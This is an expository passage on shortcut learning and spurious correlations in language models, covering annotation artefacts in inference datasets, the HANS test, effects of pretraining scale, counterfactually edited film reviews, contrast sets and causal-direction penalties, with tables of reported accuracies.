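If the question describes a patient's symptoms, for instance, the contexts might be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an established technique, also collects several answers, but it asks the same question in the same context and takes a majority vote. This method varies the context deliberately, and its final answer may be one that was improbable in every context. When the answers share no core, the model should decline to answer.

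Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM because a language model returns written reasoning along with its answer. A classifier's label "waterbird" doesn't show whether it relied on the bird or the lake behind it, but a written chain of reasoning might mention the lake. When two answers disagree, the model can look for the step where their reasoning diverges.

The procedure is a sketch, without experiments, and Lopez-Paz concedes several limits. The benefit of written reasoning depends on how faithfully it describes the way the model reached its answer. The result can only be as good as the contexts the model thinks of, and if there are too many, they may have nothing in common. There is no general method for deciding which variations should leave an answer unchanged, which is a new form of the old problem of choosing environments. Lopez-Paz also discusses the objection that enough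 training data would make all this unnecessary, and replies that new environments keep appearing.

The most serious concession is that the contexts of one model are not independent sources. They all draw on the same training text, so comparing them can reveal an answer that depends on framing but not an error that runs through the whole corpus. Detecting such an error, Lopez-Paz says, requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The same weakness applies to cues inside the question. Varga's name is in the review whether the model answers as a critic, a linguist or a film student, so a model that has learned to rely on the name may give the same answer in all three roles for the wrong reason. The procedure would catch this only if the model itself listed the director's name as irrelevant and then answered the question with the name changed, which is an environmental edit.

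## Word overlap in natural language inference and the effect of scale

In the regression, the environmental feature is a named variable, but in text someone first has to notice it. The best-known case comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether, given a premise, a second sentence (the hypothesis) is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral).

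Models need hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs to learn this task, and researchers paid crowd workers to write them. For SNLI, a dataset from 2015, each worker saw a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". MultiNLI, from 2018, used the same procedure with ten genres of English.

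### What the hypotheses gave away

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

They called the patterns behind these scores *annotation artefacts* and traced them to the workers' habits. Negation is a quick way to contradict a caption, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may also have introduced some artefacts. Their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became markers of entailment. Another artefact involves both sentences. Workers often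 wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

"Not" is a causal feature here, because deleting it from the bamboo example changes the right answer. A model makes a mistake if it labels any hypothesis containing "not" a contradiction, whatever the premise.

To see whether full models made such mistakes, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons. And 73% is far above the hypothesis-only classifier's score on that group, which is zero by construction.

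Artefacts are also hard to delete. If researchers drop every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artefact. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove artefacts either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), three language models wrote the hypotheses, and classifiers given only those hypotheses still did well.

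### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to equate shared words with entailment. They used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Half the pairs are entailments, and a model that relies on word overlap gets only that half right. The pairs target three versions of this shortcut. The table shows a pair on which each version fails, with BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

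| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise and hypothesis where it fails | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
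| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the last two columns. On the ordinary MultiNLI test, the same model scored 84%.

Passive sentences show the failure most clearly. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two nouns in the premise is a causal edit because the hypothesis no longer follows, even though the words are the same. BERT got essentially all the entailed passives right and essentially none of the non-entailed ones, so it answered "entailment" almost every time, whether or not the nouns were swapped.

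The test is reasonable in difficulty. Linguists scored 97% on a sample and crowd workers 76%, and the crowd workers made about as many errors on entailed pairs as on the rest. BERT also seems able to handle the necessary grammar, since it had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. They counted 2,158 MultiNLI pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can use the negation to label these pairs correctly and still apply the overlap rule elsewhere.

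Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% on every part of HANS. But when all the passives in the added pairs were non-entailments, BERT labelled every entailed passive as a non-entailment, apparently because it had replaced the word-overlap cue with the passive.

These results are old, and this version of BERT has only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which is tiny by current standards. The results still matter because they started an argument about whether larger models would do the same.

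### A simple rule and memorised exceptions

Training penalises a model for every wrong answer, including those on the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, but those pairs did not correct the model. Lopez-Paz hypothesises in his 2026 book *The Invariance Principle* that models "quickly learn a simplistic pattern that addresses the majority of training examples" and memorise the minority that contradict it. Suppose the training photographs in the cow and camel example include a few cows on beaches. The model would label those photographs correctly because it had memorised them, but it would still get new cows on beaches wrong.

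The usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, shows how this could happen. The penalty is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Once a model has learned the overlap rule, typical pairs add almost nothing to the penalty, and most of what remains comes from the exceptions. The model can reduce the remainder by learning how word order affects meaning or by memorizing the label of each exception. Either way, the training error falls to nearly zero, and further training then changes the model little.

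*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) demonstrates the process in a small artificial problem. One feature determines the label but has small numerical values, so the model learns it slowly. A spurious feature has larger values and usually matches the label. The model learns the spurious feature first, which lets it classify most examples correctly, and then fits the rest using noise unique to each one. After that, training no longer pushes it to learn the feature that determines the label.

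This account fits BERT only partly. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT for far longer than usual. Its accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. If BERT had merely been memorising the exceptions, the extra passes would not have helped with HANS sentences it had never seen. The account fits much better for a copy of BERT without pretraining, the initial training on general text. That copy stayed at 50% on HANS, the score of a model that always answers "entailment".

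### The argument from scale

If pretraining lets a model learn from exceptions, more pretraining might remove the problem altogether. The strongest argument for this is that a pretraining corpus is much more varied than a fine-tuning dataset. Across novels, news reports and forum arguments, the same words appear in sentences with different meanings, and "not" appears in plenty of true statements. A model that relied on one association throughout would predict much of this text badly, so training should stop it from relying on any single association. In effect, the corpus supplies a huge number of environments, and nobody has to label them as they would for invariant risk minimisation. On this argument, the model already represents who did what to whom by the time of fine-tuning, so a few counterexamples are enough to teach it that the task depends on this. In the extreme version, which Lopez-Paz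 calls the "scaling hypothesis", a model with enough data would see every correlation under every environment.

Tu and colleagues' main results look good for this view. RoBERTa is a model with BERT's design and ten times as much pretraining text.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
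| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

HANS accuracy rises much faster than MultiNLI accuracy, but RoBERTa-large's overall HANS accuracy of 77% is less impressive. If the model gets nearly all the entailed pairs right, it gets only about 54% of the non-entailed pairs right.

Tu and colleagues then asked where the gains came from. By their count, MultiNLI contains 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. The gains were also largest for the type of overlap with the most counterexamples in MultiNLI. About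 85% of the 727 pairs are of the lexical-overlap type, and RoBERTa-base scored 89% on that part of HANS, compared with 70% on the constituent part and 64% on the subsequence part. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from a minority of counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data.

The removal test is somewhat harsh because it also takes out many ordinary pairs. In the remaining data, high overlap almost always means entailment, so even a careful learner might infer that the task is to detect overlap. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Tu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise paraphrases and tested it on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share the same words but often differ in meaning. Also training it on other datasets, including MultiNLI, raised its accuracy from 36% to 46%. Removing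 228 counterexamples from the paraphrase data cut that to 38%, while removing the 727 from MultiNLI made no significant difference. The extra data had helped BERT learn from the counterexamples in the paraphrase data but could not replace them.

PAWS also shows how much results depend on the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the larger pretrained models scored between 40% and 43% on it, about the same as the model without pretraining, which scored 41%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than HANS sentences, which come from a handful of templates. Models trained directly on HANS sentences quickly reach 100%, while models trained directly on nearly 12,000 PAWS sentences struggled to reach 90%.

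More pretraining can coincide with a worse result. *UNMASK* fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, where a mention of a demographic group can act as a cue for toxicity. Accuracy on each model's worst combination of group and label was 59% for BERT and 56% for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS. One possible reason is that certain groups are associated with hostile language across much of the web. The argument from scale depends on a cue's associations varying across the corpus, and some may vary very little.

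*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) tested fine-tuned models more broadly, comparing 19 of them on many pairs of training and test sets. On some pairs, the best models scored above 90% on both sets, and the paper suggests no longer using these pairs to test robustness. On other pairs, models still scored lower on the test set. When trained on SNLI and tested on inferences involving named entities, OPT-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of BERT-base, had the smallest drop of the 19, from 91% to 67%. The method of fine-tuning may also matter. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that two studies reporting strong generalisation both presented the task as text to complete, instead of attaching a new, randomly initialised classifier to the model.

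Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a harder benchmark, BOSS, which pairs one large training dataset with three shifted test sets for each of five tasks. For language inference, the training set is MultiNLI, and the shifted sets include legal contracts and ANLI, which people wrote to fool models. According to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), models that perform better on the BOSS training distributions also tend to perform better on the shifted sets. That mildly favours scale, though such scores don't isolate any one cue. A model can also handle word overlap and still do badly on other tests. RoBERTa, trained in *UNMASK* to discount known cues, scored 78% on HANS but between 27% and 32% on the three parts of ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%.

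### Prompted models

The argument from scale is strongest for large models that answer from instructions alone, with no fine-tuning on crowd-written pairs. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested such models on the Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. GPT-4 did far better than BERT had. It scored 100% on the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, 74% for subsequences and 80% for constituents, compared with 86% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

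The Llama 2 models behaved very differently when the prompt included three worked examples from MultiNLI. On non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, accuracy fell with size, from 75% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 49% at 13 billion and 4% at 70 billion. The largest model still got 58% of ordinary pairs right, so it was not answering "entailment" to everything. ChatGLM3-6B probably was, since it scored zero on the non-entailed pairs and 36% on ordinary ones. Yuan and colleagues report the same inverse trend without worked examples, but their numbers don't clearly support this for Llama 2, whose 70-billion-parameter model beat both smaller ones on two of the three heuristics. Llama 3 fits the claim better, since its larger model did worse on those two.

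The worked examples in the prompt may have introduced the cue. Three examples from MultiNLI cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 84% to 39%, while examples from the shortcut datasets raised it to 90%. Each prompt had only three random examples, so some of this could be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues also find that asking models to reason step by step reduces their reliance on shortcuts. The constituent pairs show that the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

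| Model | Direct answer, entailed | Direct answer, non-entailed | Step by step, entailed | Step by step, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 1% | 54% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84% | 11% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4 does improve here, though its score on non-entailed subsequence pairs drops from 74% to 61%. Llama 2 13B gains 41 points on the non-entailed pairs, which the paper presents as a success, but loses 42 on the entailed ones. It answers "entailment" less often and is no better at distinguishing the two. Llama 3 70B shows some real improvement and some of the same shift away from answering "entailment", with its average rising from 48% to 60%.

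Another test in the Suite makes an environmental edit by adding a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The edit does not change the correct answer, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 54%. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often, which suggests that it associates negation with that answer. But adding "and red is red" five times, which involves no negation, lowered its accuracy to 67%, so much of the drop may come from the oddness of the added text.

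The newest models tested in the Suite date from 2024, so its results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. A high score on HANS would not prove that these newer models don't rely on word overlap, because the test has been public since 2019 and may be in their training text. *ThinkBench* (2025) avoided this problem by rewriting its test questions, but it covers reasoning problems rather than language inference. All the models it tested, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lost some accuracy on the rewritten questions, and larger models were more robust.

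### From a correlation to a cue the model uses

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the overlap rule before they could test for it. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates the suspicion as well as the test:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. The program runs these patterns on 5,000 training examples and keeps those that are associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a held-out portion.
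3. It drops any pattern that does not seem to sway the classifier on real counterexamples, as in the film example.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the right answer, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by a significant amount, the method concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

The method selected ten patterns from MultiNLI, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and hypothesis length. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, although both had trained on the same data and so had the same correlations available. Three patterns that BERT relied on to predict contradiction had no detectable effect on RoBERTa.

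The strength of a correlation is also a poor predictor of whether a model will use it. When "never" appears in a MultiNLI pair, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high as when it doesn't. The odds are 10 times as high for pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, but neither model used that pattern. A model can fail to use a strong correlation because the pattern is too rare to reduce the training error much, or because another feature already gives the answer. The second reason seems likely here, since such sentences often contradict each other and a model that uses their meaning doesn't need the pattern.

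On film reviews, the method found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, and BERT used none of the 13 that the method could test. The paper counts this as a success because the task is about sentiment words. But the result was almost guaranteed. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to replace it with another negative expression, so the prediction should change only if BERT depended on that particular word.

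The edits are fairly reliable, since 94 of the 100 accepted rewrites checked kept the right answer. But when several patterns occur in one sentence, the method removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The method also misses cues that can't be written as a line of code, such as a topic or a general style. The language inference results cover only BERT and RoBERTa, which the researchers chose because earlier work had established which cues each model uses.

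## Edited film reviews and the question of what counts as causal in text

The rewrites in *UNMASK* are environmental edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected causal edits instead. They hoped a model trained on both versions of a text would learn which parts determine the answer.

### Reversing a review with few changes

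The researchers took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, and paid crowd workers 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment. Each revised review had to be coherent, with no unnecessary changes. After checking the revisions by hand, the researchers had 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews.

One reviewer described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. In subtler edits, a world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic", and one editor made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks.

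If editors change only the opinion in a review, the rest of the text appears once with each label. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word. When the original and edited reviews are combined, "horror" no longer predicts the label, because each negative review of a horror film is paired with an edited positive version. In the edited reviews alone, the association is reversed.

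The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a linear classifier, which adds up a learned weight for each word.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80% | 51% | 87% | 82% |
| 1,700 edited | 58% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| 3,400, half of each | 84% | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| 3,400 original | 85% | 54% | 90% | 86% |

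The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. That result overstates its reliance on cues like "horror", because a classifier that adds up words also can't detect sarcasm or the effect of "supposed to be". When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, the linear classifier still scored 58% on the originals, so the remaining text carried some weak cues.

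BERT handled the edits much better. Replacing half of its training reviews with edited versions lowered its accuracy by about 2 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 on edited ones. Part of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits, because BERT could also distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Results on text that no one had edited are better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% on Amazon reviews, from 79% to 83% on Twitter posts and from 85% to 89% on Yelp reviews.

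### Contrast sets

Edited examples can also be used only for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists, in most cases the dataset's creators, to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. The specialists did not look at any model's answers while editing, so that their changes would not target one system's quirks. The edited versions of a single example form a *contrast set*. A model is *consistent* on a set if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

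They did this for ten datasets. On IMDb, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on 488 edited reviews, and it was consistent, meaning correct on both reviews, for 77.8% of the pairs. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. If the 93.8% also holds for the 488 originals, 77.8% is about the lowest consistency possible, which means BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. Nearly all its failures would then be pairs in which a causal edit did not change its answer.

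Results on other tasks were much worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. A grammatical parser that scored about 96% on a standard benchmark was consistent on only 17% of such pairs. It seems to have attached "with" based on the words before it, regardless of what came after. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a contrast set and still fail on variants outside it.

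### Why training on edits helped less than hoped

The gains on film reviews did not carry over well to language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited sentence pairs improved accuracy on text from new sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust to deliberately difficult examples. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

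Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something. An editor can reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as an environmental cue would, and a model learns to ignore it.

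The paper's first analysis uses a linear model. If editors change every causal feature, training on the combined original and edited data recovers the invariant predictor. If they change only some, the resulting predictor can be worse than one trained without the edits. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, it is worse whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total causal signal, measured by how far apart the two labels' averages are.

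Next, they sorted real edits to SNLI by type and trained a separate RoBERTa model on each type. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, half edited, and a comparison model was trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training data | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on changed quantities | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Word replacements | 80% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
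| Insertions | 68% | 79% | 66% | 55% |

Training on either kind of edit improved accuracy on edits of the same kind and lowered it on the others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on a broader category, the replacement of whole phrases, did less harm. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit, so training on one type does not always lower accuracy on the others.

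Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit while holding the total at 1,400 examples. Adding more edits of the usual kind soon stopped helping, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary SNLI data did better. Edits moved BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, and lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Ordinary pairs were probably already enough for RoBERTa to learn the features that the edits were meant to teach.

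The edits also strengthened a known spurious correlation. Workers asked to turn a pair into a contradiction often added a negation, as the original SNLI workers had done, so an even larger share of the hypotheses with "no" or "not" were contradictions. Accuracy fell from 63% to 56% on MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but is not a contradiction, and from 58% to 50% on a test that adds an irrelevant negated clause to the hypothesis. The edits also tied word overlap more closely to entailment, although models scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS whether or not they were trained on the edits.

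Looser edits might help if narrow ones are the problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to reviews. Training on the edited reviews improved sentiment classification both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and in some settings it beat training on human edits.

### Can a single word be a legitimate signal?

So far, words like "fantastic" have counted as causal and words like "horror" as cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject that division in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding "all simple feature correlations are spurious", including the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and so judges the sentence as a whole. Gardner and colleagues call a task a *competency problem* if no feature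 on its own makes any label more likely than another.

Real data deviate from this ideal, and the paper models the deviation as the selective rejection of examples. If someone draws examples from perfectly balanced language and, with probability *r*, discards any that combine "amazing" with a negative label, the share of positives among the remaining examples with "amazing" is 1/(2 − *r*). Discarding half of the negative ones therefore gives two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that share unchanged but makes the imbalance easier to detect. A word whose reviews are 55% positive is one standard error from an even split after 100 reviews, and ten after 10,000. In a large enough dataset, almost every word will show a statistically significant imbalance.

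The theory also predicts that editing removes correlations between single words and labels if about half of the edits change the label. This prediction relies on strong independence assumptions, which the paper calls unrealistic. Every edit in the IMDb contrast sets changed the label, and words were about as strongly correlated with labels after editing as before. In the BoolQ sets, typically 43% of edits changed the label, and nearly all the correlations disappeared.

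It is not clear whether removing the correlation between words like "amazing" and positive reviews would be desirable for a sentiment classifier. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues say that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. They object only to treating this as evidence that a machine understands language.

*Informativeness and Invariance* replies that the argument conflates two properties. A feature is *informative* if knowing it alone changes the odds of the label. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. The paper uses a toy grammar to show that neither property determines the other. The grammar's sentences have a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious".

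Suppose that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The subject then helps predict the sentiment, but swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes it. Now suppose that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones use "wasn't". Positive sentences are equally likely to say "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective helps predict the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it.

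On this account, a correlation is worrying when a feature helps predict the label, but changing the feature wouldn't change the label. This is true of "pizza" but not of "delicious." A new group of reviewers may well dislike pizza, whereas "delicious" would have to change its meaning to mislead a classifier in the same way. This account seems the better guide for anyone who wants a reliable classifier, but it requires knowing which changes leave the label the same, and that can't be learned from the dataset's statistics.

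### Necessary but not sufficient

Invariance separates "pizza" from "delicious", but it puts "wasn't" in the same group as "delicious", and researchers have long treated negation as a spurious feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* explains why negation is different from a director's name by borrowing two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* (PN) of a feature for a label is the chance that the label would change without the feature, among examples that have both.
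- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

This invented example uses the premise "A man is asleep on a bench", the feature "not", the label "contradiction" and a dataset consisting of the seven hypotheses below. For simplicity, the edit deletes or adds "not", whereas under the paper's definition it replaces a word with a random one that fits.

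| Hypothesis | Answer | Edit | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is not asleep. | Contradiction | Delete "not" | Entailment |
| The man is not on a bench. | Contradiction | Delete "not" | Entailment |
| The man is awake and not cold. | Contradiction | Delete "not" | Contradiction |
| The man is asleep. | Entailment | Add "not" | Contradiction |
| The man is cold. | Neutral | Add "not" | Neutral |
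| The man is old. | Neutral | Add "not" | Neutral |
| The man is waiting for a bus. | Neutral | Add "not" | Neutral |

Deleting "not" changes the answer in two of the first three rows, so its probability of necessity (PN) is 2/3. Adding it produces a contradiction in one of the last four rows, so its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1/4. For a director's name in a film review, both probabilities are zero. The paper calls a feature with low PN and low PS *irrelevant*, and one with high PN and low PS *necessary* but not sufficient. Both kinds of feature count as spurious because the paper defines spuriousness as 1 − PS.

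These values apply to a feature in a particular dataset. If the table had more neutral hypotheses, the PS of "not" would fall, though its meaning would be the same. The definition of PS also gives an odd result in one of the paper's own examples, an artificial task in which a string of numbers is labelled 1 if either the first two numbers match or the number 2 appears, but not both. The paper treats the presence of 2 as a necessary spurious feature. Removing it always reverses the label, so PN is 1. But adding it to a string labelled 0 also always reverses the label, so PS is 1 as well, and by the paper's definition the feature is not spurious. A high PS therefore does not mean that a feature determines the label regardless of context, since nobody could predict the label in this task from the presence of 2 alone.

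The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is still useful because they need different tests. An environmental edit is enough to test an irrelevant feature. Changing a necessary feature should change the prediction, so researchers have to hold it fixed and change the context, as HANS does with word overlap. The new context can add difficulties of its own. RoBERTa-large scored only 56% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS but 94% on non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with high overlap, and BERT scored 13% and 83%. Much of the failure on HANS may therefore come from constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, and less from overlap itself.

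The effects of training remedies also depend on whether the feature is needed for the task. One remedy is to balance the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. When the researchers tried this with an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of a hypothesis, a model trained only on examples with the marks did equally well on examples without them. But a model trained on balanced pairs with high word overlap did poorly on low-overlap pairs. Another remedy is to erase the feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing "!!" did little harm, but erasing word overlap sharply lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, because that information was necessary for working out the answer.

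### Whether the rating or the text comes first

For irrelevant features, the goal is counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing a factor *Z* never changes the prediction. This is hard to check or train for directly because ordinary data contain no pairs of texts that differ only in *Z*. Veitch and colleagues derive a pattern that any counterfactually invariant model's predictions must show in ordinary data, which depends on whether the label or the text came first.

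When a viewer writes a review to explain a star rating, predicting the rating from the review means inferring a cause from its effect. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this *anticausal learning*. Predicting an effect of the text, such as a "helpful" vote that readers cast after reading it, is *causal learning*.

When the rating came first, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of *Z* among reviews with the same rating (*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*), but they may still vary with *Z* across all reviews. In the example of the director's name, the opinion classifier predicts "positive" for 78% of the reviews with the name and 22% of those without it, because that director's films got better reviews. Among the truly positive reviews, it predicts "positive" for 85%, with or without the name.

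When the label comes after the text and is related to *Z* only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of *Z* overall, or *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*. For example, people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also click "helpful" more often. A model that predicts the votes without using the reviewer's mood should give cheerful and gloomy reviews the same distribution of predictions. If the association arose from how reviews were selected for the dataset, the first condition can also apply.

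Researchers can turn each condition into a penalty and add it to the ordinary training error. The penalty measures the distance between the model's predictions for different values of *Z*, either within each label or across all examples. Choosing the wrong version can make the model worse. For example, a penalty across all examples would push the opinion classifier to shrink the gap between 78% and 22%, although that gap reflects real differences in the films.

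Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that their form correlated with the star rating. The right penalty for this case is the one applied within each rating, and with it, switching the form changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, with lower accuracy. In a task with real text where the label came first, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than a model with no penalty.

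With negation as *Z*, the penalty within each label also improved accuracy on the hardest group of MultiNLI examples, while the penalty across all examples did no better than ordinary training. The improvement is slightly surprising, since a model needs to use negation for this task. But a perfect classifier automatically satisfies the condition within each label, because it makes the same prediction for all examples with the same label. The penalty within each label therefore allows a model to use negation correctly, whereas the penalty across all examples does not.

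The causal direction between text and label also affects whether unlabelled text is useful. Jin and colleagues start from the principle that the process producing a cause and the process turning it into an effect carry no information about each other. Extra unlabelled text should therefore not help a model learn to predict labels when the text causes the label, but it may help when the label causes the text. Their review of more than 100 studies found published results consistent with this.

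| | Rating first, then text | Text first, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A viewer's star rating | Readers' "helpful" votes |
| Penalise differences in prediction between values of *Z* | Within each rating | Across all reviews, if a common cause links *Z* and the label |
| Extra unlabelled text | May help | Should not help |
| Adapting to a new mix of texts | Harder | Easier |

The last row, also from Jin and colleagues, holds because people can write about different things without readers changing how they label the text. This does not mean that causal learning is safer in general. If the link between *Z* and the label changes instead, Veitch and colleagues need extra assumptions in the causal direction, but not in the anticausal one, to guarantee that an invariant model carries over.

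Following this advice requires knowing whether the text or the rating came first, which is often unclear with reviews. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the order from the text. They scored the sentiment of each sentence and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they concluded that the writer had weighed the evidence and then rated. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they concluded that the rating had come first, since psychologists have found that quick judgements of an experience depend on its peak and its end. By this test, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. The inference is speculative because the test shows only which average is closer to the rating, not when the writer chose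 the rating.

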